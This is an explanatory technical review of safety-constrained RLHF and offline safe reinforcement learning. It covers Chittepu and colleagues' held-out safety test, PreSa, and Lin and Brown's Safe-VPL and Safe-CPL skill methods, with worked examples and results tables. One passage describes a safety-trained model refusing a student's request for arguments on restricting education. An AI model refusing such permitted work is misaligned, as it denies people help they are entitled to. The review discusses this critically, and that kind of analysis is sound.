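Safe RLHF pushes the average cost towards the limit during training, but it doesn't check whether the finished model meets the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds this check. The method sets some prompts aside, trains a candidate model on the rest, and tests it on the reserved prompts. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

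The test computes an upper bound on the candidate's true average cost:

$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost on the $m$ reserved prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the accepted risk of error. Chittepu and colleagues accepted a 10% risk and usually reserved 4,000 prompts, which makes $t$ about 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 3, the safety margin is about 0.06. A candidate with an average cost of −0.05 would fail a limit of zero, because its true average might be slightly positive, while one with an average of −0.10 would pass. With 100 prompts, the margin would be 0.39.

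The candidate also trains under a stricter limit than the one in the test. During training, the software adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, because a policy adjusted many times on the same prompts tends to look safer on those prompts than on new ones.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method has at most a 10% chance, or whatever risk the developer chooses, of returning a model that breaks the limit. The proof requires the average harm score to be roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which is unlikely if some users are looking for ways around the safeguards.

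In 30 trials with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so the result supports the promised rate. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 model judged their method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. It judged them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. Chance could plausibly explain the small lead in harmlessness.

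A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, and Chittepu and colleagues fitted that model to comparisons alone. They describe the terms for the safe and unsafe marks as a way to inflate the costs of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones, and leave them out. But the marks also set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful answers, which comparisons alone cannot do. A policy with an average cost below zero may therefore be well within what people consider safe, or well outside it. Restoring the marks would fix this without changing the test.

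"No Solution Found" also counts as safe by definition. Chittepu and colleagues leave the next step to the developer, who might go back to the model from before the safety training. That model may well be worse than the rejected candidate.

### Safe or unsafe, without a cost model

Robots and self-driving cars make many decisions in a row, so small errors in a reward or cost model can accumulate along a trajectory. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore introduces PreSa, a method that trains a policy directly from human labels without fitting either model. People compare how well two clips accomplish the task and mark each clip as safe or unsafe. PreSa doesn't use comparisons of which clip is more dangerous because, according to Gong and colleagues, these are often scarce and costly.

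The software first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate recorded behaviour. It then scores a clip $\tau$ by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is than the reference policy to act as in the clip:

$$\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In this sum, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The task comparisons use a Bradley–Terry formula with similar scores, so training makes the policy more likely to take the actions shown in the clips people preferred.

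The safety marks work like a classification test. The policy now tends to imitate clips that score above the average of all clips, so those clips should be safe. If a clip scores 2 points above average, the formula gives a "safe" mark a probability of 88% and an "unsafe" mark 12%. Training has to keep the average probability of the marks people gave at or above a chosen level, and a multiplier again gives safety more weight whenever the average is too low. When people prefer an unsafe clip because it does the task well, the preference label pushes its score up and the safety label pushes it down, and the multiplier determines how much each counts.

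Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on simulated robots and cars, using labels that a program computed from the true rewards and costs. The table shows averages for three groups of tasks. It also includes a version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks, and CDT, which was given the true rewards and costs. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Tasks | PreSa, reward | PreSa, cost | Safe RLHF, reward | Safe RLHF, cost | CDT, reward | CDT, cost |
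|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (10 tasks) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| BulletGym (4 tasks) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MetaDrive (3 tasks) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

PreSa was the safest of the three in every group but also earned the least reward. It exceeded the cost limit on 3 of the 17 tasks, while the adapted Safe RLHF reached or exceeded it on 13. A stricter setting generally made PreSa safer but reduced its performance somewhat. On a task where a drone flies in circles, raising the required probability from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54.

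A smaller experiment with real people gives more direct evidence on the value of separate questions. People watched pairs of clips from a driving simulator and gave three kinds of label in separate sessions: which car did the task better, whether each clip was safe, and which clip was better overall. Gong and colleagues trained PreSa on the first two kinds and a standard preference method on the third. They also trained the adapted Safe RLHF. Evaluators who did not know which method produced each clip judged 85% of PreSa's driving safe, compared with 77% for the method trained on overall preferences and 63% for Safe RLHF.

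The gap between 85% and 77% is at most about three trajectories in each of the two driving tasks. PreSa also had more information to learn from, because it received safety marks as well as comparisons. Training on overall preferences led to safer driving than Safe RLHF did. People evidently take safety into account even when nobody asks about it, and separating the labels doesn't help if the training method handles them badly.

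### What the separate question leaves open

If the north-east rater on the square map answers a separate question about safety, her labels show whether she considers clip C dangerous. A reward fitted only to safety judgements also contains no preference for a corner, so Lin and Brown use such a reward for comparison in their tests.

Asking about safety separately works only if people can distinguish it from the other qualities they are asked to judge. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that workers might struggle with the distinction, so they wrote two guides with examples. A worker may still mark an answer as unsafe because they dislike it, and the labels would not show that this was the reason.

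The instructions also determine what counts as harm. The 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF include "controversial topics, politics", so a fair summary of a political dispute could count as unsafe. One of the team's successful attacks was a request for the advantages of restricting access to education. The second-round model listed some, while the final model refused. A student preparing for a debate might reasonably see the refusal as the worse answer. Workers may also overlook a danger that no category describes.

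Even with clear instructions, a cost model pools the judgements of people who disagree. It combines their comparisons as any Bradley–Terry fit does, and their safe and unsafe marks act as a majority vote, so the cost that best fits the marks is positive only when more than half of the workers mark an answer as unsafe. If 60% do, the cost is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and if 40% do, it is about −0.41.

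For example, most Black raters but only a minority of White raters called the DICES conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. In a pool of similar raters that was 80% White and 20% Black, about 43% would mark it as unsafe. If everyone else were counted as answering "safe", the best-fitting cost would be −0.29, and training would treat the chatbot's reply as harmless. The multiplier and the statistical test both use the cost model's scores, so neither would correct this.

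Separate questions also create more work. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt. With four answers, workers give each one a safety mark, then compare six pairs for helpfulness and the same six for harmlessness. One overall question would require only six comparisons and no marks. The team paid its workers an estimated $7 to $9 an hour and described the total expense as substantial. PreSa doesn't need the harm comparisons, but it still needs a safety mark for every clip. Lin and Brown object that these methods need labels that already distinguish the task from safety. Preferences collected with one overall question don't make that distinction, so a developer who wanted to use them this way would have to pay for new labels.

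## How can shared safety be learned without safety labels?

Lin and Brown's method learns a behaviour to suit each kind of rater. Because all the raters avoid hazards, these behaviours do too, although the method never isolates the crowd's judgement about safety. A second policy then solves the new task by switching among the behaviours. Nobody has to mark anything as safe or unsafe, but the developer must know which preference labels came from the same person. The method's safety proofs require conditions that a robot with momentum can break, and the proven limit on accidents loosens with every switch.

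### The trouble with adding rewards

The simplest way to reuse the crowd's labels is reward combination. The developer fits a single reward model $\hat r$ to all the labels and trains the new policy on a weighted sum:

$$(1-\omega)\, r_{\text{new}} + \omega\, \hat{r}.$$

The weight $\omega$ must be high enough to keep the robot out of hazards and low enough to keep it on its task. Suppose the new task gives 1 point for each step near the middle of the square map. A shortcut through a hazard would give the robot four extra steps near the middle, but the learned reward deducts 10 points for the one step in the hazard. The shortcut lowers the robot's weighted total once $10\omega$ exceeds $4(1-\omega)$, so $\omega$ must be above about 0.29.

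If most of the labels came from north-east raters, the learned reward also favours their corner. If it favours the corner by 0.5 points per step, the robot still does better in the middle for any weight below 0.67, so a weight of 0.5 would work. If it favours the corner by 3 points per step, the weight must be below 0.25, and no weight meets both requirements.

The developer doesn't know these numbers in advance. Unanimous labels don't show how large the penalty is. Lin and Brown also found that the learned reward was often on a much larger scale than the task reward, so they had to shrink and rescale it first. Choosing a weight by trial and error would require measuring safety on the new task, which is difficult when nobody has written down what counts as unsafe.

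Lin and Brown instead leave the task reward unchanged and limit the behaviours, or skills, that the robot can use. In the robot example, the robot has a skill for driving to each corner, and every skill steers around hazards. A preference for the north-east corner does little harm in a skill, because the robot can use a different one when it needs to go elsewhere, whereas the same preference distorts a reward by giving the policy points for that corner on every task.

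### Inferring what a rater wants

The labels don't mention corners, so the software has to infer each rater's goal from her choices. It does this with variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* to adapt AI systems to individual users. For example, a household robot would put the dishes where a particular person keeps them.

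The method uses two neural networks. The first, an encoder, summarises a set of one rater's labelled pairs in a latent variable, a short list of numbers that represents the rater's preferences. Lin and Brown use four numbers and sets of 16 pairs. Because 16 choices leave some doubt about those preferences, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number instead of an exact value. The software draws a value $z'$ from this distribution and passes it to the second network, a reward model $r(s,a,z')$, which can score the same clip differently for different raters.

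Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all sets $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim q(z' \mid S)}\Big[\sum_{(\tau^1,\tau^2,y)\in S} \log P(y \mid \tau^1,\tau^2,z')\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z' \mid S)\,\|\,p(z')\big).$$

Here $q(z' \mid S)$ is the encoder's distribution for the set, $y$ is a label, and $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of that label under $r(s,a,z')$. The first term is high when the model assigns high probability to the rater's choices. If the encoder produced the same values for every rater, the model could do no better than about 50% on a pair that north-east and south-west raters rank in opposite orders.

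The second term penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from a fixed reference distribution $p(z')$, called the prior. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a version in which the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty stops the encoder from giving every set its own remote value, which would mean memorising the labels. It also keeps the useful values in a known area, where another policy can find them later.

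Suppose the kinds of rater would differ on 8 labels in a set, and knowing the rater's corner raises the probability of each of these labels from 50% to 90%. The first term then gains $8 \times \ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 4.7. Telling four equally common kinds of rater apart adds an average penalty of at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. The gain exceeds this minimum, so keeping the raters distinct can be worth the penalty.

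When a comparison involves a hazard, however, every rater prefers a safe clip to the hazardous clip C. Knowing who the rater is hardly helps to predict these choices, so the reward model can learn to penalise hazards for every value of $z'$. The method therefore tends to store goals in the latent variable and shared preferences in the rest of the reward model, although the objective does not enforce this split. Any taste common to all raters would also count as shared, even one unrelated to safety.

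Poddar and colleagues tested the method on disagreements between simulated users, because no large dataset of real people with such divergent preferences existed. In one test, two users ranked four kinds of pet and agreed on the best and the worst but not on the two in between. Where the users disagreed, an ordinary reward model predicted 63% of the choices correctly, and the team's model predicted all of them. In another test, one user judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other by honesty. Where these users disagreed, the ordinary model did no better than chance, while the team's model was right about 75% of the time.

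The encoder can also fail. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports "posterior collapse", in which the latent variable carries no information about the user and the reward model ignores it. To help the encoder distinguish between users, the method compares each user with a fictional one who makes the opposite choices. This remedy might need adapting for shared safety, because the fictional user would also prefer hazards. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that the encoder stopped producing valid numbers in two simulated environments, one with a humanoid robot and one with a kitchen.

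If the encoder collapsed in the robot example, the method would have only one reward model and effectively one skill. The robot could still avoid hazards, but it would probably always drive to the most popular corner.

### Why the labels must be grouped by rater

According to Poddar and colleagues, their method needs only one addition to ordinary RLHF data, which is that labels come in sets from the same person. Such sets are easy to collect when people label in batches, and the developer doesn't need to know whether two sets came from the same person. However, the rater must keep the same goal throughout a set, because the encoder describes the whole set with one latent variable. If a set mixed several people's labels, it might contain both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and no single goal would explain both.

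Small sets are a particular problem for safety. Suppose a set has only one pair, and both clips enter a hazard. The rater picks the clip that spends less time there. The set doesn't show that she would have preferred a safe clip to either, so the method may learn a skill that copies the unsafe clip she chose. If half of all clips were unsafe and the software paired them at random, a quarter of the single-pair sets would contain only unsafe clips. With 16 pairs, the chance that every clip is unsafe is about one in four billion. Lin and Brown give this explanation for the loss of safety they saw with smaller sets.

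A few careless labels matter less. In Poddar and colleagues' tests with chatbot answers, the method still beat an ordinary reward model when a quarter of a new user's labels were wrong. When half were wrong, the labels carried no information about the user, and the two did equally well.

### Turning preferences into skills

A reward model only scores behaviour, so the next step is to train a policy $\pi_l(a \mid s,z')$ that also takes the latent variable as input. Lin and Brown's first version, Safe-VPL, uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without letting the robot experiment. The labelled clips come from these same recordings, which mix safe and unsafe driving.

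The software draws values of $z'$ from the prior and uses $r(s,a,z')$ to score the recorded steps for each value. It then trains the policy to favour recorded actions that lead to high total scores. The result is a single network whose behaviour depends on $z'$. It drives the robot to the north-east corner, and around any hazards on the way, when given a value typical of north-east raters, and to the opposite corner when given one typical of south-west raters.

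Some values do not correspond to any kind of rater. The encoder may place the four kinds in four clusters, and how the policy behaves for values between the clusters then depends on how the networks generalise. A skill produced by one of these values might usefully head for a point between two corners, but no rater's labels directly confirm that it is safe.

Poddar and colleagues noticed that the learned rewards for different values of $z'$ could differ greatly in scale, which makes it harder to train one policy on all of them. They replaced each state's reward with its average probability of being preferred to other recorded states, in effect a Borda count for each kind of rater. This suits personalisation but could weaken safety. Suppose a hazardous state scores 0, an ordinary one 0.5 and the preferred corner 1. Compared with ordinary steps, one step in a hazard loses 0.5 and two extra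 steps at the corner gain 1, so driving through the hazard to get those two steps raises the total. The formulas for Safe-VPL use the original rewards, which can keep a large penalty for hazards.

### Learning skills directly from comparisons

The second version, Safe-CPL, trains its skills without reinforcement learning. It adapts the method from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which starts from a different account of how people choose. In the usual account, people prefer the clip that collects more reward. But if reward comes only at the goal, a clip that moves towards the goal and one that moves away both collect none, and most people would still prefer the first.

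People may instead judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than collected reward did.

An action's advantage, $A^*(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected total from acting optimally throughout. In a common form of reinforcement learning that also encourages some randomness, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

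$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ controls the amount of randomness. The worse an action is, the less likely the best policy is to take it. Hejna and colleagues use this relation to write the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the policy itself. With the latent variable included, it becomes

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \mid z') = \frac{e^{f(\tau^1)}}{e^{f(\tau^1)} + e^{\lambda f(\tau^2)}}, \qquad f(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t, z').$$

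The factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both equal 1, and two clips each show one step from the same state. If the policy takes the first clip's action 80% of the time and the second's 20%, the formula predicts that the rater prefers the first clip with 80% probability. Fitting the preference labels therefore directly makes the actions in preferred clips more likely. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 gives the rejected clip less weight, which keeps the policy closer to the recorded actions.

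Lin and Brown found that training the encoder and the policy together this way was unstable, so they now train the encoder with a reward model first, as in Safe-VPL, then discard the reward model and fit the policy with the encoder fixed. Safe-CPL can learn its skills from the labelled clips alone, while Safe-VPL normally uses additional recordings.

Preference labels based on regret, rather than total reward, can rank an unsafe clip above a safe one. If a robot accelerates towards a wall until it can no longer stop, the regret comes from the acceleration. A clip that starts later and shows the robot braking as hard as it can has no regret, even though it ends in a collision. It would therefore rank above a safe clip that contains one clumsy turn. The proof that all raters prefer safe clips to unsafe ones relies on adding up rewards, so it doesn't apply to regret labels on such clips.

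The learned policy can still be safe. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels their method finds the best policy for the rater's reward, and a large enough penalty makes that policy strongly avoid the acceleration. But the policy keeps some randomness, so with $\alpha = 1$, an action with an advantage of −10 would still have a probability of about 0.005%.

### Choosing skills for a new task

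For the new task, a high-level policy $\pi_h$ takes the current state and outputs a value of $z'$. The low-level policy turns this value into a movement. Training finds the high-level policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) + \beta_{\text{reg}} \log p(z')\big], \qquad z' = \pi_h(s), \quad a \sim \pi_l(a \mid s,z').$$

$Q(s,a)$ estimates how much reward the robot will earn on the new task after action $a$ in state $s$, but it doesn't account for hazards. The low-level policy stays frozen, so training can change which skill the robot uses but not how the skill works.

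Suppose the robot starts near the west edge and has to reach the middle. The high-level policy can alternate between the north-east and south-east skills, which together carry the robot east. Near the middle, it can alternate between skills for opposite corners to hold the robot in place. If a hazard lies in the way, the skills steer around it, even though the robot earns no points for doing so. They react to the current state, so they can also handle hazards that move between episodes.

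The term $\log p(z')$ keeps the high-level policy near latent values that were common in training. Without it, training on the task reward alone might favour an unfamiliar value that drives the robot through a hazard. With a standard bell curve as the prior, setting all four numbers in $z'$ to 1 instead of zero lowers the term by 2, before multiplying by the weight $\beta_{\text{reg}}$, and setting them all to 3 lowers it by 18. Lin and Brown also limit each number to within three standard deviations of the mean.

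The high-level policy can learn by trying out skills in the environment or from recordings alone. Training from recordings adds a penalty to the objective, weighted by $\beta_{\text{BC}}$, for actions that differ from the recorded ones. Some recorded actions are unsafe, so this penalty can push the policy towards unsafe behaviour, though only within the limits of the available skills. Lin and Brown tuned $\beta_{\text{BC}}$ for each environment, choosing among 1, 20, 200 and 2,000. Their method avoids the weight $\omega$ but has its own weights to tune, although they found $\beta_{\text{reg}}$ easier to set than $\omega$.

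Restricting the robot to learned skills also limits what it can do. If the new task were to push a box, combining trips to the corners might not work, while a policy free to choose any movement could learn to push. Lin and Brown assume that the crowd's goals are varied enough for the learned skills to solve the new task.

### Switching between safe skills

The safety proof builds on the earlier result about unanimous judgements. It treats the encoder as if it sorted the labels into groups, one for each latent value. Every rater in a group prefers safe trajectories to unsafe ones, so with unlimited labels the group's reward also ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones. This holds even if the encoder puts a south-west rater among north-east raters, because all of them agree about hazards.

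Such mistakes do affect the skills' goals. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the labels in the north-east group come from other kinds of rater. Lin and Brown prove that the learned reward still orders two trajectories correctly if they are more than $|\mathcal{T}|\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ places apart in the north-east ranking of all $|\mathcal{T}|$ trajectories. With 100 trajectories and 5% of the labels misplaced, the threshold is about five places.

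The next step is to show that switching between skills is safe. If each skill is optimal for its reward, it produces only safe stretches of driving, and a sequence of safe stretches contains no unsafe step. The proof depends on a condition stated only in passing, that safe trajectories are feasible. They must be feasible from wherever the previous skill left the robot, and they aren't always.

For example, a robot might be in a narrow corridor that ends in a wall. Touching the wall is unsafe, and the brakes can reduce the robot's speed by at most 2 metres per second each second. The robot first uses a skill for fast driving and heads for the wall at 5 metres per second for 1.6 seconds, going from 12 metres away to 4 metres away. This stretch is safe because the robot touches nothing. The high-level policy then switches to a skill for careful driving, which brakes as hard as possible. But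 stopping from that speed takes 6.25 metres, so the robot hits the wall at 3 metres per second.

The fast skill caused the crash because it was optimal only for its own 1.6 seconds. A skill that maximised reward over the whole episode would have started braking at least 6.25 metres from the wall, so every point on its path would have had a safe way out. Both versions of Lin and Brown's method account for later outcomes to some extent, since offline reinforcement learning estimates future rewards and regret includes later consequences.

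The next skill must also have learned how to get the robot out of danger. Suppose a hazard lies directly east of the robot. The north-east skill would pass it on the left and the south-east skill on the right, so alternating between them can cancel the two turns and send the robot straight at the hazard. A skill that was optimal from every state would still turn away in time, but these skills learned from recordings that may contain few such head-on approaches.

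Control engineers have a stricter solution. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a design called Simplex, which has a backup controller and a set of states that the robot provably never leaves while the backup is in control. The backup takes over when the robot gets too close to the edge of this set. In the corridor, the set would include a speed of 5 metres per second only at distances of at least 6.25 metres. But computing this set requires a model of how the robot moves and an explicit definition of danger, and Lin and Brown want a method for cases where nobody can supply that definition.

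### How many accidents imperfect skills can cause

Trained skills are never perfectly optimal, so Lin and Brown also derive a limit on the expected number of violations, $N$. Suppose the high-level policy uses $m$ skills in an episode, each skill's expected total is at most $\delta$ below the best possible, and each violation costs $K$. Their theorem states that

$$N \le \frac{m\,\delta}{K}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 10$, each skill contributes at most 0.05 violations, so three contribute at most 0.15. However, the high-level policy may choose a new skill at every step. With 200 switches, the limit is 10 violations per episode, which is too weak to be reassuring.

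This is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a skill's full shortfall every time the policy selects it, even for a single step. If mistakes were spread evenly over 200 steps, the total would still be only 0.05. But the high-level policy learns from the task reward alone, so if one skill makes mistakes where driving through a hazard saves time, training will tend to select that skill in those places.

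The theorem also has a gap that can make its limit on violations too low. The proof relies on every violation lowering a skill's total by at least $K$, but an unsafe route can earn extra goal points that offset part of the penalty. Clip C, with one step in a hazard, is worth −2 to the north-east rater, and the safe clip A is worth 5. If A is the best clip available, a skill that always produces C falls short by 7 points. The limit is then 0.7 violations, but the skill commits one every time.

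Counting these extra goal points, $G$, closes the gap and changes the limit to $m(\delta + G)/K$. For clip C, $G$ is 3 and the limit is exactly 1. If three skills each had a shortfall of 0.5 and up to 3 extra goal points, the limit would rise from 0.15 to 1.05 violations.

A developer could not calculate either limit for a real system, because nobody knows the best possible total or the size of the penalty. But the formula does give a reason to switch skills less often. Keeping each skill for 50 steps would reduce the number of selections from 200 to 4 and the original limit from 10 to 0.2.

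Lin and Brown discuss another reason to use each skill for longer. Some safety rules limit total cost instead of banning individual actions. Suppose a rule allows one unit of cost over two steps. One skill incurs a unit at the first step, and another skill incurs a unit at the second. Each skill obeys the rule on its own, but switching from the first to the second after one step incurs two units.

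Using one skill for the whole episode would prevent this, but the robot could then only drive to a corner. Shorter periods would allow more destinations, though the robot might overshoot the middle before it could change direction. Shorter periods also make it harder to train the skills from recordings, because the recordings don't show which skill each stretch of driving belongs to.

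## How well did that method work, and on what?

In simulation, robots that used the method committed about 97% fewer safety violations than robots that learned from the task reward alone, and they did their tasks almost as well as a system that knew the true penalty. The gain over reward combination was less clear, because most of it came from one of the six environments. That gain grew when one group of raters supplied most of the labels. However, all the raters were simulated, and the new tasks stayed close to what they already wanted.

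### Six simulated environments

Lin and Brown adapted six environments from two public collections of safety tests for reinforcement learning. One of them, Reach, is the square map with four corners.

| Environment | What the raters want | What they all avoid | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One of four corners | Six hazards that move between episodes | Any place on the map |
| Run | A speed of 0 or 5 | Leaving the lane between two walls | Any speed from 0 to 5 |
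| Circle | A circling speed of 0 or 6 | Leaving the area between two walls | Any speed from 0 to 6 |
| Ant | One of four directions | Breaking a speed limit | 40 directions |
| Swimmer | One of four directions | Breaking a speed limit | 40 directions |
| HalfCheetah | Forwards or backwards | Breaking a speed limit | Forwards or backwards |

The robots can drive through the walls in Run and Circle, and every step on the wrong side counts as a violation. In the last three environments, the goal is to move as fast as possible in the given direction, which conflicts with the speed limit.

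Most of the new tasks lie between the raters' goals. In Run, some raters want the robot to stand still and others want it to go at full speed, and a new task might require a speed of 2.5. Lin and Brown chose the corners in Reach so that combined trips to them would cover the places in between. The experiments therefore test whether the method can blend behaviours the raters asked for, but include no task that needs a new kind of behaviour, such as pushing a box. In HalfCheetah, the runner can only go forwards or backwards, and the raters already wanted both, so this environment has no new tasks.

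The clips came from agents that Lin and Brown trained for each goal. An agent spent the first half of its training on the goal alone and the second half on the goal plus the safety penalty. The software recorded everything the agent did. The recordings therefore contain a lot of skilled and safe behaviour, which the method can learn to copy. A developer who can't write down the penalty would need another source for such recordings, perhaps careful human drivers.

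A program then labelled pairs of clips in sets of 16. Each kind of rater contributed 5,000 sets, or 80,000 comparisons, so an environment with four kinds of rater had 320,000. That many comparisons would take people 270 to 440 hours at three to five seconds each, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

The labels for Safe-CPL, the version that learns skills directly from comparisons, were based on regret instead of total reward. Lin and Brown computed the regret from the estimates of another agent, which they trained on the complete reward until it stopped improving. The simulated raters thus judged each action with far better foresight than a person watching a short clip would have. Any difference in results between Safe-CPL and the other methods may also reflect the different labels, not only the training methods.

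### Results on the new tasks

Lin and Brown compared their two versions with four alternatives. The "oracle" is given the true penalty and has to keep violations at zero. A task-only policy learns only from the new task's reward. The third alternative fits a reward to safety-only labels, which the program creates by comparing clips by the penalty alone, and adds that reward to the task reward. The fourth, reward combination, does the same with the ordinary labels, which mix the raters' goals with safety.

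In the main test, all methods learned the new tasks from recordings, without practising. The table gives reward first and safety cost second. Random actions earn a reward of 0, and the oracle earns 1. A cost of 1 means as many violations as the task-only policy commits.

| Environment | Task only | Safety-only labels | Reward combination, equal weight | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
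| Reach | 1.04 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.17 | 0.98 / 0.07 |
| Run | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Circle | 1.27 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 0.00 | 1.09 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.00 |
| Ant | 1.23 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.08 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.01 |
| Swimmer | 2.39 / 1.00 | 1.34 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.02 |
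| Average | 1.46 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 |

Safe-VPL's improvement over the task-only policy is large and consistent. In HalfCheetah, the task-only policy broke the speed limit 696 times per episode on average, and Safe-VPL broke it fewer than three times. Lin and Brown summarise the results in their slides as a safety cost about 97% lower than with task-only training.

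Safe-VPL did worst on safety in Reach, where it still had 0.4 violations per episode, compared with 0.1 for the oracle. Reach accounts for nearly all of Safe-VPL's average cost. It is also the only environment where the danger changes from episode to episode. In the other five, a policy has to stay within a fixed boundary or speed limit, which is easier to learn than a general rule about keeping away from hazards.

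A safe policy can earn more than the oracle. In Circle, reward combination did so without any violations, and in Swimmer the policy with safety-only labels earned 34% more than the oracle with very few violations. A method can therefore score near 1 and still fall well short of the best possible result. In Circle, both versions of the method missed a good part of the reward that a safe policy could have earned, probably because they could only use the skills they had learned.

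Reward combination also did slightly better than the method in Run. It did worse in Reach and failed badly in HalfCheetah, where it earned less than half the oracle's reward and still broke the speed limit 74 times per episode. The policy with safety-only labels used nearly the same training procedure and scored 0.93 there, so mixing goals and safety in the labels seems to have caused the failure.

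Without HalfCheetah, reward combination would average 0.90 in reward and 0.04 in cost, compared with 0.92 and 0.03 for Safe-VPL and 0.92 and 0.02 for Safe-CPL. So when all groups of raters were the same size and the two rewards had equal weight, the method's lead came mostly from HalfCheetah, the one environment where it had no new task to solve.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which is too few to rank methods with similar scores. A single run can also distort the results for reward combination. In Ant, that method averaged 38 violations with a standard deviation of 59, which is possible over three runs only if one of them produced most of the violations.

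In a second test, the robots could practise the new tasks in the simulator. The averages barely changed: 0.95 in reward and 0.02 in cost for Safe-VPL, 0.93 and 0.02 for Safe-CPL, and 0.82 and 0.04 for reward combination. The method also learned faster than an oracle that started from scratch, since it only had to learn which skills to choose. (It had already used a large set of recordings and labels to learn the skills themselves.)

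The figures for reward combination probably contain a mistake. In four of the six environments, the raw reward and cost at equal weight are identical in the two tests, including the spread between runs, even though the tests used different training procedures. Somebody probably copied one set of results into the wrong table, so the equal-weight comparison may be wrong in one of the tests. Others could check this using the code Lin and Brown have published.

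### A penalty smaller than the theory requires

Lin and Brown's theorem requires a penalty above $2LR$ to guarantee that every rater puts safety first, where $L$ is the number of steps in a clip and $R$ is the largest goal reward per step. Outside Reach, clips last 64 steps. With goals worth up to 1 point per step, the penalty would have to be above 128, but it was 10.

The simulated raters did not always put safety first. In Run, a rater who wants a speed of 5 gives 64 points to a clip in which the robot runs at that speed throughout. If the robot spends five steps of the clip outside the lane, the clip still earns 14 points. A clip in which the robot stands still inside the lane earns about 5, so the rater prefers the unsafe clip. Yet the robot stayed in the lane with both versions of the method when they learned from such raters.

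The condition guarantees that safe clips come first, but the skills can be safe without it. A skill has to find the best behaviour available to the robot. Running outside the lane is no faster than running inside it, so the best behaviour for this rater is to run at full speed inside the lane, whatever the size of the penalty. In the environments with a speed limit, breaking the rule does increase the reward before the penalty, because the reward is the robot's speed in the chosen direction. But with a penalty of 10, a step above the limit is worthwhile only if the robot goes more than 10 units faster.

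The experiments didn't meet the theorem's condition, so their good results don't test it. They suggest that the method can work with a moderate penalty when there is little to gain from breaking the rule. A rule is harder to learn when breaking it saves a lot of time, as when a hazard blocks the only short route to a goal. None of the six environments tests that case systematically.

### The choice of weight and the largest group

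The two rewards don't have to be weighted equally. Lin and Brown tried ten weights on the learned reward, from 0.1 to 1, first with groups of equal size and then with one group that supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. The table shows averages over all six environments.

| Method | Equal groups, reward | Equal groups, cost | One dominant group, reward | One dominant group, cost |
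|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward combination, average of ten weights | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
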